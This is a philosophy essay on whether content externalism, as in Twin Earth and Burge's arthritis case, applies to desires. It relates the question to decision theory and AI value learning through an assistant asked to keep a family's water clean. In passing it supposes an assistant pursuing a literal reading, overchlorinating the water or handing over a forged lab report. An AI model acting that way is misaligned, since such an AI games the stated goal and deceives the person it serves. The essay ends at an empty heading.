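# Content externalism about desires and what a preference is about

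## What does it mean for a desire to be about something?

Content externalism is the view that what some thoughts are about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, not just on the state of their brain. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the best-known arguments for it in the 1970s. Most of the standard examples are beliefs, but desires and preferences are also about things. If externalism holds for desires, two people whose brains match exactly could want different things. Whether it does matters for decision theory, which bases its account of rational choice on preferences, and for value learning, the part of AI research in which a system has to work out what a person wants and then help them get it.

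Suppose a woman asks an assistant to "keep my family's water clean". The assistant could be a person or a machine. She might want the tap to look clear, or the water to be H2O with nothing harmful in it, or the people in her family to be safe from what they drink. On an ordinary day one job does for all of these. On other days they come apart:

| What happens | Tap looks clear | Tap water is clean | Family is safe |
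| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A filter removes the sediment and leaves the lead | yes | no | no |
| Air bubbles turn harmless water milky | no | yes | yes |
| The tap carries invisible lead, but the family drinks only bottled water | yes | no | yes |
| The tap is fine, and the children drink bad water at school | yes | yes | no |

"My family" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the people who are her family today or to whoever is her family in ten years.

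### Content and satisfaction conditions

Philosophers use the word "content" for what a mental state is about. English usually expresses content in a that-clause, as in "she wants that the water be clean." If she also believes that the water is clean, her belief and her desire have the same content but are different kinds of mental state. The word "content" is deliberately vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* treats it as a rough synonym for "meaning" and explains a belief's content as the way the belief represents the world as being. A desire's content is a way the person wants the world to be.

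When people say that they want tea or water, they name only a stuff and leave out part of what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She could own a cup of tea without ever drinking it, or she could drink one, and either could happen soon or only someday. There seems to be a fact about which of these would give Nora what she wants (presumably drinking a cup soon), but the word "tea" doesn't specify it. Some philosophers still hold that desires can be for objects, partly because animals seem to want things without grasping propositions. The usual reply is that an owl's desire for a vole has the same hidden structure, because catching one soon would satisfy it but catching one someday probably would not.

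The satisfaction condition of a desire is how the world must be to fulfil it, whether or not the person ever finds out. On the standard view, this condition is the same as the desire's content, so a desire that p is satisfied exactly when p, just as a belief that p is true exactly when p.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue in *Getting what you want* that the standard view is false. In their example, Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she stays where she is. They argue from the premise that if p would fulfil someone's desire however p came about, then she is disposed to do whatever she believes will bring p about. Millie is not disposed to drink the only milk she thinks she has, so she has no desire that drinking milk would fulfil however it came about.

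One could object that Millie spoke loosely and really wants fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply by comparing two people who say "I live in Paris". A woman who lives just outside the city has to take it back when pressed, but a man who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, does not. Millie is like the man. She does want milk, even though she also wants fresh milk. An opponent could still say that the desire for milk does incline Millie towards the spoiled carton, but that her disgust is stronger. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the standard view against cases like this.

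The woman's desire may have a richer content than her words, or its satisfaction condition may be narrower than its content. The assistant does not have to settle this dispute, because on either account "the water is clean" leaves out part of what must be true for her desire to be satisfied. An assistant that aimed only to make that sentence true could dose the tank with so much chlorine that nothing lives in the water and nobody can drink it.

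### Direction of fit

Beliefs and desires relate to their contents in opposite ways, a difference that philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have called direction of fit. Suppose the woman's tap carries lead. If she believes that the tap is clean, her belief is wrong and she should change it. If she wants the tap to be clean, her desire need not be wrong, and it is the water that should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives, and reports no consensus on what the comparison literally means. Some philosophers explain the difference by what ought to match what, and others by what tends to cause what, since facts tend to produce true beliefs while desires tend to produce the facts that fulfil them.

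Observing the world can show that a belief is false, but being unfulfilled doesn't make a desire mistaken. When we try to find out what a desire is about, a mismatch between the desire and the world is therefore no evidence that anyone has misidentified the desire.

### Getting what one wants without noticing

"Satisfied" has two senses. A desire is satisfied, or fulfilled, when the desired state of affairs occurs. A person feels satisfied when she has a certain experience, usually because she believes she has got what she wanted. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* uses the first sense, which does not require the person to know or feel anything, and repeats an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit meets a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never sees the stranger again. The stranger later recovers, so Parfit's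 desire is fulfilled even though he never hears of it.

In the water request, too, fulfilment and the feeling of satisfaction can occur separately. If the assistant replaces a lead pipe that the woman never knew about, it helps fulfil her desire without giving her any feeling. If it hands her a forged laboratory report, she feels satisfied even though her water is as bad as before. She might also want to feel reassured, and the forged report would fulfil that desire, but it is a different desire with a different content.

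### What does a utility function take as its input?

A preference is a comparative desire: wanting one thing to be the case more than another. The woman wants clean water, and she also prefers harmless cloudy water to clear water with lead in it. Decision theorists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns numbers to options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, a function u represents her preferences when, for any options A and B,

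u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when she finds B at least as desirable as A.

A utility function can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). The function's numbers represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 would do as well as 1, 2, 100.

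To measure how much more she wants one thing than another, Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles. Give water with lead a utility of 0 and clear, harmless water a utility of 1. Now offer her harmless cloudy water for certain, or a gamble between the other two, and adjust the odds until she does not mind which she gets. Say this happens when the gamble has a 99 per cent chance of clear, harmless water. Then

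u(cloudy) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

The cloudiness hardly bothers her. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative distances between options are now meaningful.

All of this assumes that someone has already specified the options. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory distinguishes outcomes, which people want or dislike, from states of the world, about which they are uncertain. An act is a function from states to outcomes, and the utility function takes those outcomes as its input. Fitting a cheap filter yields clean water if the pipes are sound and water with lead if they are old. The value of fitting it is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely the woman thinks each state is.

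According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most philosophers take the objects of preference to be propositions, while economists commonly use bundles of goods. But whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a house, build a shelter or carve a sculpture, so she cares about what she can get with the goods. Propositions handle this better, but the modeller still has to choose which propositions describe the outcomes. If the modeller writes down the best outcome as "the tap runs clear", then a clear tap with lead and a clear tap without it count as the same outcome and get the same utility. No axiom rules this out, so a person's preferences can be complete, transitive and precisely measured while the model is wrong about what she wants.

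### Inside and outside the head

Something has to make it the case that she wants clean water and not merely a clear tap. The debate about externalism asks whether that something is all inside her. An internal duplicate of a person is an exact copy of her in every respect that does not depend on her surroundings. (A penny's shape belongs to the penny itself; its being in somebody's pocket depends on where it is, and a duplicate penny could lie in the street.) The main terms can then be put in a sentence each:

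- Content externalism is the view that the content of some mental states depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings.
- Content internalism is the view that the thinker's internal states alone fix content.
- Wide content is content that can differ between internal duplicates in different surroundings.
- Narrow content is content that internal duplicates must share.

Internalists accept that surroundings influence what people want. A childhood beside a polluted river may well have caused the woman's concern about water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* uses two medical examples to distinguish this kind of influence from what externalists claim. Radiation can cause cancer, yet having cancer is an internal condition of the body. A mark is a mosquito bite, however, only if a mosquito made it, so an indistinguishable mark made by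 a surgeon would not be a bite. Externalists think that some contents are like the bite, in that they depend partly on things outside the person. They can still hold that the desire itself is in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* gives the example of sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun produced it.

Externalists also differ over which surroundings matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* distinguishes natural-kind externalism, on which contact with a substance helps to fix what a word such as "water" means, from social externalism, on which a community's norms help to fix what its members think. Both views are relevant to the woman's request. "Water" names a substance, and in Putnam's Twin Earth example a duplicate thinker lives on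 a planet where a different liquid runs from the taps. "Clean" and "family" depend more on other people's standards, such as legal limits for lead or the rules of adoption. Externalism itself is disputed. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, 20 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and the rest gave some other answer.

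### Which people are "my family"?

Say that the woman's family today is her husband Daniel and her daughter Ruth. In a few years she and Daniel divorce, and she adopts a son. If her desire was de re, it was about Daniel and Ruth themselves, however anyone describes them, and it would still take clean water in Daniel's new flat to fulfil it. If her desire was de dicto, it was for whoever fits the description "my family". It now covers the son and has probably let go of Daniel. The sentence she used allows both readings, and she may well have had both desires without ever having had a reason to tell them apart. (The word "my" adds a complication of its own, since it concerns desires about oneself as oneself.)

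The distinction between de re and de dicto desires also affects the externalism debate. A desire about Ruth herself requires Ruth to exist, so if the woman had an internal duplicate who had never had a daughter, the duplicate could not have that desire. Externalism is therefore fairly easy to defend for de re states, and most of the controversy concerns de dicto ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the same distinction in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* to define an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its user wants. Suppose the AI buys apples because it thinks the user likes apples, but the user prefers oranges. The AI is aligned on the de dicto reading, because it is trying to do what the user wants, whatever that may be. On the de re reading it fails, because the user doesn't want the particular thing it is trying to do. Christiano adopts the de dicto reading and allows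 that the other would be defensible. Under his definition, an aligned assistant can still misidentify the object of a user's desire, so the problem of identifying it correctly remains.

### Questions that are easy to run together

Externalists and internalists disagree about what fixes the object of the woman's desire. The candidates include the state of her brain, the chemistry of what comes out of her tap and the way her neighbours use the word "clean". How anyone could find out what the object is, and whether getting it would be good for her, are separate questions.

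As long as the user believes that clear water is always clean, she will buy the same filters whether she wants clean water or clear water, so the assistant can't tell from her purchases which she wants. The two desires still differ, because if someone told her about the lead in her water, a desire for clean water would send her to a plumber and a desire for clear water would not. Sometimes the assistant can ask her. Christiano suggests that an aligned AI would decide whether to ask by weighing how much the matter means to the user, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

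Whether fulfilling a desire benefits the person who has it is a question about well-being, not about what the desire is for. Heathwood describes a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Some theorists respond by counting only the desires that a person would have if fully informed. Heathwood suggests that eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because it frustrates so many of his other desires. Both replies assume that the man wants the pie. The allergy is a reason to warn him, and perhaps to hide the pie, but it does not show that he wanted something else. An assistant that concludes a user cannot have meant what she asked for because it would harm her is confusing what she wants with what would benefit her.

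A desire can also be fulfilled without benefiting the person who has it, even when nothing goes wrong. Parfit doubted that the stranger's recovery made his own life go better, although it was exactly what he had wanted. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that desires differ both in their objects and in the person for whose sake they are held. A parent, for example, can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Similarly, clean water for Ruth would fulfil the woman's desire whether she wanted it for Ruth's sake or because a sick child would make her miss a week's work.

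## Do the Twin Earth and arthritis arguments apply to desires?

The best-known arguments for externalism are thought experiments about internally identical people in different surroundings. Putnam varies the chemistry of a liquid, and Burge varies how other people use a word. Philosophers usually discuss both as arguments about beliefs, and some think they fail for desires.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours and where people on Earth have duplicates. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well, but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and his duplicate lives on Twin Earth, and both call the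 local liquid "water". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Oscar and his twin are in the same internal state.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and not to XYZ, while his twin's word applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
3. Words that apply to different things differ in meaning.
4. So a speaker's internal state does not settle what his words mean.

(Human bodies contain a lot of water, so strictly speaking a man full of XYZ could not be Oscar's duplicate. The argument works equally well with a metal such as aluminium.)

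Most of the dispute concerns premise 2, because Oscar would have called XYZ "water" if he had come across it. Putnam answers that Oscar would have been wrong. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", other things count as water only if they are the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and it may take chemists a long time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. Putnam also gives a real-life example. He cannot tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same idea of both, yet his word "elm" applies to elms and not to beeches.

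So far this argument is about words, and Putnam describes Oscar and his twin as having the same thoughts. Colin McGinn, Burge and others extended it to thoughts. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, describes a man called Adam who knows no chemistry and thinks, "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope." His twin thinks the same words. According to Burge, Adam hopes that there is water nearby, while his twin hopes that there is "twater", an invented English word for XYZ. The twin has never come across water or met anyone who has, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept of water. And if his thoughts were about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, although he manages in his surroundings just as well as Adam does. Hoping for something is partly wanting it, so Burge's example already involves desire as well as belief.

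In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig (2025) finds these reasons unconvincing. Burge doesn't defend the theory of concept acquisition he relies on, and the twin could live well enough with false beliefs about water, because XYZ keeps him alive just as water would. Dierig argues from translation instead. When the twin says "There is water within one kilometre", he says something true, because his word applies to XYZ. The same sentence in English would be false of Twin Earth. Translations have to preserve truth, so the English sentence doesn't translate his, and what he says gives us no reason to think he believes there is water nearby.

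An internalist could insist that the twin has the water belief as well as the twater belief, since the twin would picture and recognise the two liquids in the same way. Dierig replies that anyone who pictures elms and beeches in the same way would then have to believe that every tree they took for an elm was also a beech. That is absurd, because most people who can't tell elms from beeches still know that they are different kinds of tree.

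### Does Oscar want what his twin wants?

Suppose Oscar and his twin both say "I want water", meaning they want to drink some soon. If the Twin Earth argument applies to desires, drinking H2O satisfies Oscar's desire and drinking XYZ does not, while the reverse is true for his twin. On the standard view, their desires then have different contents, although nothing inside the two men differs.

Woodling (2016) argues in *Externalist Thought Experiments and Directions of Fit* that the thought experiments support internalism when applied to desires. Woodling also gives a good reason for treating beliefs and desires alike. Oscar goes to the kitchen because he wants water and believes that water will come out of the tap. If "water" contributed one content to the belief and another to the desire, the two together could not explain why he goes. Woodling uses this point against externalists who would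 give up externalism about desires but keep it about beliefs. But the point also gives anyone already convinced that Oscar's belief is about H2O a reason to think that his desire is too.

We can test this more directly by moving Oscar. A spaceship takes him to Twin Earth while he is asleep. He wakes up and asks for water, and someone hands him a glass of XYZ, which he drinks with pleasure. Has he got what he wanted? (He has only just arrived. If he stayed for years, his word "water" might come to refer to XYZ, which is a separate problem.)

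If Oscar visits Twin Earth wanting to drink water and drinks a glass of XYZ, an externalist should say that he hasn't got what he wanted. Burge points out that an English speaker who visits Twin Earth and calls XYZ "water" is making a mistake, because he is still speaking English. If Oscar is wrong to think that the glass contains water, then drinking what is in it does not fulfil his desire to drink water.

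In a passage that Woodling quotes, Noam Chomsky leans the other way about a similar traveller, who keeps asking for what comes out of the tap and calling it "water". Chomsky asks whether the man has changed his beliefs about water without any evidence, or whether those beliefs allowed for the new liquid all along. The second sounds more reasonable. But a third possibility is that Oscar has kept his old beliefs and acquired a false one about what is in the glass, like someone who mistakes gin for water.

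### Thirst

Even so, it is natural to feel that Oscar asked for a drink and got one. In Woodling's version of the test, a traveller has lived on Twin Earth for so long that, according to some externalists, his "water" now refers only to XYZ. He then drinks from a bottle of H2O that he brought from Earth. Those externalists must say that his desire is still unfulfilled and that he needs another glass of what seems to him exactly the same stuff to fulfil it, which Woodling finds incredible.

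An externalist can reply that the traveller has two desires, to quench his thirst and to drink water, and that the bottle fulfils only the first. Most desires for water are instrumental, that is, people want it as a means to something else. Instrumental desires usually lapse once someone achieves the end in another way. If a woman wants to catch the 8.15 bus to get to work and a neighbour gives her a lift, she doesn't mind missing the bus. We would say that she got what she wanted, because she got to work. When we say the same about the traveller, we may be thinking of his thirst.

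Woodling thinks that people often don't desire a particular chemical kind. Someone who just wants a drink is thinking of a clear, nearly tasteless liquid and does not care about its structure. To find out whether a desire has been fulfilled, Woodling would tell the person everything and ask whether he still thinks he got what he wanted. A man who buys his wife a "diamond" necklace and then learns that the stones are cubic zirconia will say that he didn't, while a man who wanted a drink will say that he did, even after learning that the liquid in his bottle isn't H2O.

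This test works for the necklace but not for thirst. Once Oscar knows that XYZ quenches thirst, he will be content with it on either theory. He may have wanted any liquid of that sort all along, or he may have wanted water as a means and now see that another means was just as good. The woman who got a lift has no complaint either, but it doesn't follow that she had really wanted either to catch the bus or to be driven.

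Grant and Phillips-Brown's case of Millie and the spoiled milk doesn't help Woodling much, because Millie's desire is more specific than the report of it. Woodling needs a desire that is less specific than the report, one that we describe as a desire for water but that somebody could satisfy without water.

The thirst reply therefore doesn't refute externalism about instrumental desires, but it removes most of the evidence for it. The Twin Earth story was meant to make it obvious that Oscar and his twin want different things. That isn't obvious when both just want to stop being thirsty, and it makes no practical difference which liquid they get.

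### Wanting the thing itself

A final desire serves no further end that a substitute could serve equally well. Suppose Oscar is a chemist who wants to know what water is made of, purely out of curiosity. On Twin Earth, he is given a flask of XYZ. He analyses it correctly and dies satisfied, without learning what water is made of. His twin, who thinks in the same words, wanted to know what XYZ is made of and could have learned it from that flask. Woodling's own test supports the externalist here, since a fully informed Oscar would say that he had not found out what he wanted to know.

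Elms and beeches provide a more ordinary case. A man who can't tell them apart reads that a disease is killing the elms in his county, and he wants them to survive. If the council treats the beeches by mistake instead, he hasn't got what he wanted, and he would say so if he found out. On a planet where people used the words "elm" and "beech" the other way round, his duplicate would want the beeches to survive.

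Desires about individuals are similar. If Ruth falls ill and her mother wants her to recover, the recovery of an identical girl on Twin Earth would not satisfy her mother's desire. Burge would describe this case more cautiously. In *Other Bodies*, he imagines swapping an apple that Alfred believes is wholesome for one that looks the same but is rotten inside. Burge thinks the content of Alfred's belief stays the same and Alfred merely applies it to a different apple. One could likewise say that Ruth's mother and her Twin Earth counterpart have desires with the same content about different girls. But the desires would still have different satisfaction conditions, so a complete description of the mother's internal states would leave out which girl has to recover.

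Her request for clean water can combine both kinds of desire. If she ultimately wants Ruth to be safe, harmless XYZ in the pipes would satisfy that desire as well as water would, but keeping some other child safe would not satisfy it.

### Is "water" a word like "here"?

Internalists have a general reply that also applies to final desires. Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, presents it as a dilemma. Either the hidden structure of the liquid matters to how Oscar thinks of water, or it doesn't.

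If the difference between the two liquids doesn't matter to him, Farkas argues, then his concept and his twin's both cover either liquid. The examples from which someone learns a word always happen to share many features that the learner doesn't care about. If those features limited the concept anyway, a person who had seen only ring-necked ducks would have a concept that excluded tufted ducks, which look similar, and that is implausible.

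If the structure does matter to Oscar, he thinks of water as whatever has the same structure as this liquid, and so does his twin. They are like two people who each think "I am hungry". Those thoughts are about different people only because different people are thinking them, and Farkas does not count that as dependence on surroundings. Woodling reports that John Searle has a similar view, on which the thinker's own point of view determines the satisfaction conditions of his mental states.

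The half of the dilemma about people who don't care about structure seems right for the thirst case, where someone only wants a drink, but the other half is less convincing. Burge replies that "water" does not work like "here". When Oscar lands on Twin Earth, his word "here" immediately refers to a new place. If "water" meant the stuff around here, he would be speaking truly if he called XYZ "water" on arrival, and his curiosity about water would already have become curiosity about XYZ.

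An internalist could answer that Oscar means the stuff that was around him when he learned the word, which gives the right result for the traveller. But Farkas already accepts that, on this reading, the word applies to different liquids on the two planets, and so different discoveries would fulfil the two chemists' desires. The remaining dispute is whether the twins also share some narrow content. Anyone who wants to give Oscar the right flask has to know both what is in his head and which liquid he grew up with.

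### The arthritis argument

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, keeps the physical world the same and changes only how other people use a word. The argument has three steps:

1. A patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for instance that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints.
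2. Now imagine that the patient's physical history up to that conversation had been exactly the same, but that doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen had used "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In this second situation, no word that the patient knows means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. He has no beliefs about arthritis. His beliefs are about the wider class of ailments, which philosophers sometimes call "tharthritis".

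In the first situation he has a false belief about arthritis, and in the second he has a true belief about something else. He is the same internally in both.

Reviewing Burge's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mohan Matthen explains how this goes further than Putnam's argument. Samples of water share an underlying nature, which can help determine what the word "water" applies to. The various diseases that count as arthritis share symptoms but no such nature, so what "arthritis" applies to has to depend on the community's convention. Putnam's argument therefore supports natural-kind externalism (also called physical externalism), and Burge's supports social externalism.

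In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers separates the two arguments by considering only speakers who do not defer to anyone else about a word. Even for them, "water" could refer to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth, but the reference of "zero" could not vary in this way. The content of the man's desire to save the elms depends on both the trees and the people who can tell elms from other trees.

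### Wanting a cure

Suppose the patient says "I want the arthritis in my thigh to go away", and the pain soon stops for good. In the second situation, he has got what he wanted. In the first, there could never have been arthritis in his thigh, so it is hard to say what would count as its going away. Woodling concludes that the externalist has misdescribed the desire. A child who wants Santa to bring a pony has a desire that nothing can fulfil, but the patient wanted to get rid of a real pain, and it has gone. If someone then told him what "arthritis" means, he would admit to using the wrong word but still say that he had got what he wanted.

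Woodling is probably right about this patient, because the patient cares about the pain, whatever it is called. A different desire avoids the difficulty. Before he sees the doctor, the patient makes a will leaving his savings to medical research, because he wants somebody to find a cure for arthritis. Years later, researchers find a drug that cures inflamed joints but not ailments of the thigh. This fulfils his desire in the first situation, but only partly in the second, where "arthritis" covers both kinds of ailment. It is possible to fulfil either desire, and he may want the cure for the sake of strangers. The only relevant difference between the situations is how other people used the word "arthritis" when he made the will.

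Burge's patient seems to have meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it, because when he is corrected he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. A sceptic might say that he just has a false belief about the word. On this view, he thinks "arthritis" means any ailment of this general sort, and in both situations he wants a cure for ailments of that sort. But if he had only picked the wrong word, he could have said that he was right about his thigh, whatever doctors like to call the ailment.

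Some patients would be more stubborn about accepting correction, and the sceptic may be right about them. An internalist could add that a patient's willingness to accept correction is a fact about what is inside him. That is true, but what the doctors would tell him is a fact about the world outside him.

McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, agrees that there is a sense in which the patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, but takes this to be a de re belief, in which the patient believes of arthritis that he has it in his thigh. He can refer to the disease as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'" without having the concept of arthritis. McKinsey also argues that Burge's example shows at most that the community matters when a person's understanding is incomplete. A researcher who had discovered arthritis but not yet named it could have beliefs about it without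 relying on anyone else's usage. And if rheumatologists voted to widen the definition, the beliefs of someone who perfectly understood the old one and had not heard about the vote would not change.

These are reasonable limits on the argument, but most of its consequences for desires still hold. On McKinsey's reading, the patient who made the will wants, of a certain disease, that somebody find a cure for it, and which disease that is still depends on what doctors mean. Incomplete understanding is also very common. For example, most people who want clean water could not say how much lead is too much and would accept an expert's figure.

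The arthritis argument still has weaker support than Twin Earth. Dierig leaves it out of the case for externalism because many philosophers doubt that anyone could believe he has arthritis in his thigh. Matthen, by contrast, thinks philosophers now tend to take for granted that people can think with concepts they only partly grasp. Intuitions may not settle the matter, since Woodling cites evidence from Edouard Machery that people's intuitions about reference vary with their academic field. The will and elm cases are better evidence about desires because it is fairly clear what the person in each case would accept as getting what he wanted.

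### Wanting something that isn't there

Externalists can allow that people want kinds of thing they have never come across. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* (Ball 2007) discusses Burge's case of Dry Earth, a planet whose people are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills their rivers and runs from their taps. Their chemists know about hydrogen and oxygen and theorize that the liquid is H2O. Burge thinks that these people have the concept of water, and Ball argues that nothing in the Twin Earth argument rules this out. If they do have it, a woman on Dry Earth can want a glass of water. She thinks she drinks one every day, but she will get what she wants only if someone brings her water from elsewhere.

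Burge allows that a community could have the concept of water even if there were no water anywhere, as long as its theories were detailed enough to distinguish water from twater and other candidates. But if the woman had no community, knew no chemistry and lived in a world without water, Burge thinks her thoughts could not be about water, because nothing would make them about water rather than twater. If that is right, she could be thirsty without being able to want water.

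## Can a desire be described by what is in the head alone?

When Oscar and his twin get thirsty, they both go to the kitchen, turn on the tap and fill a glass. According to externalists, Oscar wants H2O and his twin wants XYZ. But that difference doesn't seem to affect what they do, and anyone watching would explain both trips the same way. Internalists conclude that the two desires must have some content in common, and that psychology needs this shared content to explain people's actions.

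### The argument from explaining action

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an influential version of this argument in 1987. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, it has three premises:

1. People act as they do because of the contents of their beliefs and desires.
2. The causal powers of a mental state (the effects it can produce) depend only on what is inside the person.
3. Wide content depends partly on what is outside the person.

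So the content that explains action must be narrow.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 2. One argument for it is that we normally compare causal powers in the same setting. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a weight that most people couldn't lift on Earth, but that doesn't make the astronaut stronger. Likewise, Oscar's tap gives him H2O and his twin's gives him XYZ, but if the two men swapped kitchens, each would fill his glass with what the other used to drink.

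Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, replies that sciences often classify things by their history or setting. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by how each formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved again from different ancestors, biologists would call them a new species. Egan also imagines two physically identical answering machines that play the same sounds. One belongs to a single person, and its message means "I love you". The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel, and its message gives the hotel's name. A linguist would count these as different messages, even though the machines are the same inside. Psychologists could likewise classify desires by history or setting without supposing that the liquid on Twin Earth mysteriously influences anyone's brain.

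Fodor compared wide content to a mad physics in which every particle in the universe is an "H-particle" when a certain dime of his is heads up and a "T-particle" when it is tails up. Egan answers that this physics is flawed because the distinction explains nothing. That seems right, and it means that general principles about science can't settle the matter. We have to ask whether the difference between wanting water and wanting twater helps explain what people do. Egan concludes that psychology doesn't have to ignore people's surroundings when it classifies their mental states, but most likely will.

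### What could the twins have in common?

Egan discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Loar. We find a diary and don't know whether its writer lived on Earth or Twin Earth. In one entry, the writer says there will be no swimming today because the water is too rough. We understand why the writer stayed on the beach, and finding out which liquid was in the sea would not improve the explanation. For Loar, we understand this by grasping the conceptual role of the writer's thoughts, which is how they interact with other thoughts, perception and behaviour.

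Two thoughts can also have different roles but be about the same thing. Loar's Paul speaks English and believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris he hears about a disease called "arthrite", doesn't realise that this is the French word for arthritis, and decides that he has that too. He believes that he should take aspirin for arthritis. If he wants to get rid of what he thinks are two ailments, he will take aspirin for the first and keep looking for a remedy for the second.

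Conceptual role predicts Paul's behaviour well, but it isn't clear that a role is a kind of content. A desire's role includes what the desire leads someone to do, and doesn't determine how the world must be for the desire to be fulfilled. Roles also change easily. If Oscar learns that the village well has run dry, his desire for water will lead him somewhere else, but we wouldn't normally say that he now wants something different.

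Jackson, in *Narrow Content and Representation*, starts from the idea that to represent something is to divide up the possibilities. A belief separates the ways things might be that fit how the person takes them to be from those that don't, and a desire does the same for how the person would like things to be. Suppose Jackson and his duplicate each believe that there is an apple on his own head. One of them could be right and the other wrong, since they have different heads. Yet they agree about what is on top of the person having the thought, so Jackson says that their beliefs have the same content. (Formally, this content is a set of centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked in them.)

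Like Farkas, Jackson argues that if "water" applies to different liquids on the two planets, it does so only the way "my head" applies to different heads. In his example, he hears a man talking on the phone in the next room. The man is Fred, but Jackson has no idea who it is, and his belief that a man is talking on the phone would be just as true if it were someone else. Jackson argues that people before modern chemistry were in much the same position with H2O. Likewise, if Jackson wanted the man to lower his voice, it would be odd to say that what he wanted involved Fred in particular.

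Jackson accepts that many words have wide meanings. He could name the man next door "Harry", and if that man is Fred, the name would refer to Fred even when we talk about other possible situations. But inventing the name wouldn't change what Jackson believes is going on next door, so the meanings of the words people use to express their attitudes can be a poor guide to those attitudes.

### A desire as a table

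The two-dimensional view gives desires both kinds of content. In a simple version, which Fodor and Stephen White proposed, a narrow content is a function: it takes a person's surroundings as input and gives a wide content as output. For "I want water", it looks like this:

| Where the person learned to think about "water" | Wide content: the person wants to drink | Does a glass of H2O fulfil the desire? | Does a glass of XYZ fulfil it? |
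| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth, where the taps run with H2O | H2O | yes | no |
| Twin Earth, where the taps run with XYZ | XYZ | no | yes |
| A planet where some taps run with H2O and some with XYZ | either liquid | yes | yes |

If we call the function N, then N(Earth) is the desire to drink H2O and N(Twin Earth) is the desire to drink XYZ. Each person's wide content is a single value of N. The narrow content is N itself, which is the same for Oscar, his twin and a third duplicate who grew up with both liquids. The wide content depends on where someone acquired the concept, so Oscar still desires to drink H2O while he is visiting Twin Earth.

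Specifying what goes in the rows is harder. If the second row records what Oscar's mental word "water" would mean on Twin Earth, we need to know what makes a mental word there the same word as his. If it only has to have the same form, it will mean steel on some planets. If it has to refer to H2O, every row will contain H2O, and Oscar's twin will have a different table.

Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, avoids this problem by asking what Oscar should conclude if the liquid in the rivers around here turns out to be XYZ, and always has been. Oscar should say that water is XYZ and that he has wanted XYZ all along. This differs from asking what would have been the case if our rivers, which in fact contain H2O, had contained XYZ. On the usual view, they would not have contained water. We use the first kind of question to find which row someone is in, and the second to apply that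 row to other possible situations.

Chalmers's method also works for arthritis. The patient who left his savings for a cure would accept whatever doctors mean by "arthritis", so his table has a row for each way they might use the word. But the method assumes that the thinker could in principle reason about such suppositions, which is hard to apply to a thirsty dog. We also have to describe the imagined surroundings without words like "water", whose reference varies between planets, and critics doubt that enough other words exist.

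Chalmers suggests in a footnote that desires may need two dimensions even more than beliefs do. We can tell whether a belief is true by checking it against the person's actual situation. Oscar's belief "There is water in my glass" is true if he is on Earth with H2O in his glass, or if he has always lived on Twin Earth and has XYZ in it. A single list of such situations is enough to describe the belief's narrow content.

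One of Chalmers's examples, "I wish I were two inches taller", shows why we can't check a desire against the speaker's actual situation, as we do with a belief. A speaker who is five feet four wants to be five feet six, and one who is five feet six wants to be five feet eight. If we checked the wish against her actual height, we would be asking whether a woman who is five feet four is also five feet six. The answer would be no whatever her height, so an ordinary wish would seem impossible to fulfil. To describe the wish correctly, we have to keep how things are separate from how she wants them to be.

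### What narrow content explains

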